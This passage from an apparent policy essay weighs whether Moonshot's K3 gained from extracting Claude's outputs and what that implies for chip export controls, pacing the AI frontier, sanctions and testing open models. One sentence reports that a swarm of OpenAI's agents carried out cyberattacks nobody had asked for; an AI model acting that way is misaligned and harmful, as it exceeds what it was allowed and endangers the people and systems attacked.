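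This argument applies to K3 only if extraction supplied a large part of the gain. If it supplied a tenth, K3 would look almost as impressive without it, and the controls would look almost as weak. The claim that extraction requires advanced chips is only partly convincing. The reinforcement learning that follows requires them, but Anthropic's own chips produce the extracted answers. Extraction partly substitutes for chips, so the better it works, the less the controls achieve unless companies like Anthropic also protect their models.

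Anthropic's support for the controls doesn't depend on extraction. In a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that DeepSeek had made real innovations and still defended the controls.

People who take K3 as proof that the controls have failed must assume that Moonshot made the gain itself and that it would have done no better with as many chips as it wanted. The second assumption is much harder to defend. K3 was behind the best American models, as we would also expect if the controls were working. Heim thinks the controls have substantially slowed China despite repeated failures of enforcement, and he predicted that competitive Chinese models would appear anyway.

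A stronger claim is that the controls have helped Moonshot by forcing it to innovate. The Decoder reports the view that Moonshot built its Mooncake software because it didn't have enough chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that a talented team and strong research had made up for much of the shortage. But the controls have helped overall only if Moonshot's extra discoveries are worth more than the training it could have done with more chips, which seems unlikely. Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect companies with less computing power to discover software improvements faster, according to ChinaTalk, and companies with more of it can run more experiments. A shortage of chips probably steers researchers towards efficiency without making them more productive.

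Both sides also need to know which chips Moonshot used. Stan reported in *White House* (2026) that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the official who accused Moonshot of using banned chips. Nvidia wants to sell to China, so his view isn't neutral, but the White House has not published its evidence. The table shows what one could conclude about export controls in each case.

| | Moonshot had few restricted chips | Moonshot had many restricted chips |
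|---|---|---|
| It gained little from extraction | Controls held, and good research overcame much of their effect | Enforcement failed, so K3 is no test of controls that hold |
| It gained a lot from extraction | Controls held, and extraction made up for part of the shortage | Enforcement failed, and extraction added to the gain |

Anthropic's reading fits the bottom left of the table, and the idea that scarcity drove innovation fits the top left. Both are weaker if Moonshot had plenty of smuggled chips, because it then had less of a shortage to overcome. Smuggling would strengthen the claim that the controls have failed, but only as a claim about enforcement. Patel noted that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, which made part of the restrictions pointless. Closing that gap would take a new rule rather than the extra inspectors needed to stop smuggling.

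### Slowing down when a rival may not

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He does not want companies to stop training models.

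Amodei would limit any slowdown because of China. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". NDTV reports that he asked for tighter chip controls, action against smuggling and an end to unauthorised distillation.

His limit is right for a rival that makes all its own progress. Suppose America halves its speed, so that each month it makes only half a month's progress at the old rate. An independent rival that starts 6.5 months behind and keeps moving at the old rate closes the gap by half a month each month and catches up after 13 months.

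Now take a rival whose own research would leave it 13 months behind, but which always closes half of that distance by copying. It also starts 6.5 months behind. After t months its gap is

gap = (13 − 0.5t) / 2

which reaches zero after 26 months. The 13 and 6.5 come from IFP's estimates, and the constant half is a simplification. The last column of the table shows when the American lead would fall to three months, an invented safety margin.

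| Rival | Lead at the start | Rival draws level after | Lead falls to 3 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.5 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| Closes half the distance by copying | 6.5 months | 26 months | 14 months |
| The same rival, once copying has stopped | 13 months | 26 months | 20 months |

The two rivals that start 6.5 months behind look the same at first, but America could stay at half speed for twice as long against the one that copies. Stopping the copying would give America a larger lead until that rival draws level, which supports Amodei's request for action on distillation. It would not change when the rival draws level, because that depends on the rival's own research. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, finds a tension in asking America both to slow down and to widen its lead. The requests are compatible if the lead comes from restricting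 the rival, though America would find it hard to persuade the rival to cooperate while restricting it.

Real companies fall between these cases. Braden Hancock, who doubts that distillation explains K3, thinks Chinese progress would slow but not stop if American models stopped improving, according to Punto Informatico. He thinks Americans underestimate the skill of the Chinese teams. Even a company that never extracts an answer can see which ideas have worked in America, and can buy training tasks months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. An American slowdown would therefore also hurt an independent Moonshot, though less than a company that relied on Claude's outputs.

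The method of slowing down matters too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limiting how much computing power companies devote to developing frontier models, so that they use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. By IFP's figures, halving that computing power would eventually shorten America's lead by about 3.3 months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would eliminate a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

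American companies could instead keep developing at full speed and hold each model back longer for testing. If they waited an extra six months, a rival that learned from their released models would get access to them six months later, so the real gap might hardly change. The delay would not slow an independent rival, which might release a model that looked better than anything on sale in America, even if American companies had stronger ones in their laboratories.

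80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues that China couldn't keep pace without American help, which weakens the case that slowing down is too risky for America. If that help is mainly chips, enforcing chip controls would let America slow down more safely, even if Moonshot had never extracted anything. However, *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has opposed calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

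A government can't use any of these calculations to time a slowdown until it decides how large a lead it needs. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, every surprising Chinese release becomes a reason to postpone a slowdown, whether the gain came from independent research or was extracted from Claude.

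An agreement with China would depend less on the size of the lead. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the other country sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. This result follows from the model's assumptions and isn't evidence about Beijing, but it is a reason to share information about accidents with Chinese officials. Both governments would also need a way to check compliance, which is harder than counting missiles by satellite because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. Checks on customers would help with rented computing power, but not with data centres a company owns and uses itself.

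### When to act without knowing the cause

Anthropic and the American government have to decide how to respond before anyone settles how K3 got its abilities. If they treat an independent gain as extraction, honest customers may lose their accounts, a company may face sanctions for its own research, and China may retaliate. They may also expect the rival to slow down and be unprepared when it doesn't. If they treat extraction as independent research, the extraction continues. Officials might then abandon chip controls as useless, or reject a slowdown because they think the rival would keep going anyway.

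Let p be the probability that the rival used extraction, C_false the cost of acting when it didn't, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when it did. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose Anthropic is considering stricter identity checks for customers. Wrongly imposing them costs 1, mostly in inconvenience, and wrongly leaving them out costs 9. (All the costs here are illustrative.) The threshold is

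1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

For sanctions, suppose that a mistaken sanction costs 6, because of the damage to an innocent company and the risk of retaliation, and that failing to impose a justified one costs 4. The threshold is

6 / (6 + 4) = 60%

Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of extraction should support the checks, because imposing them has an expected loss of 0.7, compared with 2.7 for leaving them out. The same person should oppose the sanctions, which have an expected loss of 4.2, compared with 1.2 for doing nothing. People who agree completely about the evidence on K3 can therefore reasonably support one measure and reject the other.

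The rule assumes that acting prevents all the harm from extraction. If it prevents only half, because the rival switches to another company's model, C_miss counts for half as much. The threshold for identity checks rises to 1/(1 + 4.5), or 18%, and the threshold for sanctions to 6/(6 + 2), or 75%.

The probability also has to match the purpose of the measure. In the invented example used earlier to combine evidence, extraction was about 99% likely, but there was only a 12% chance that it had supplied most of the gain. Sanctions meant to punish fraudulent accounts would easily pass the 60% threshold, but sanctions that make sense only if extraction supplied most of the gain would not.

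Identity checks lose value with every week of delay, because the answers a rival has already collected can't be taken back. But a government can usually impose sanctions later, so it has good reason to wait if an auditor might examine Anthropic's logs within a few months.

### Measures that work under either cause

An attacker can do the same things with K3 wherever its abilities came from. Jack Clark points out in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy ideas assume a few companies control the strongest models and can block dangerous uses. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, but he is right that publishing weights removes that control. Sanctioning Moonshot or banning its Claude accounts can't recall the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

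Governments should therefore test every strong open model for hacking skills and the ability to help with biological weapons. K3's cyber skills were well behind the frontier in July, but Moonshot could train them directly, whatever the reason for the gap. Other people can fine-tune K3 or remove its safeguards, so testers need to examine modified versions as well as each new release.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body to develop such tests, according to Clark. Companies would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Even if Moonshot never volunteered its models, the body could run the same tests on them as soon as Moonshot published the weights.

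Defenders also need to use the time before open models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, before K3, open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on narrow cyber tasks. So when an American model shows a new ability to find software flaws, software companies have roughly that long to fix the flaws it can find before anyone can download a model that finds them too. Companies that make DNA to order can use the same months to improve how they screen customers. If Chinese companies turn out to be making gains independently and are speeding up, the next warning period will be shorter.
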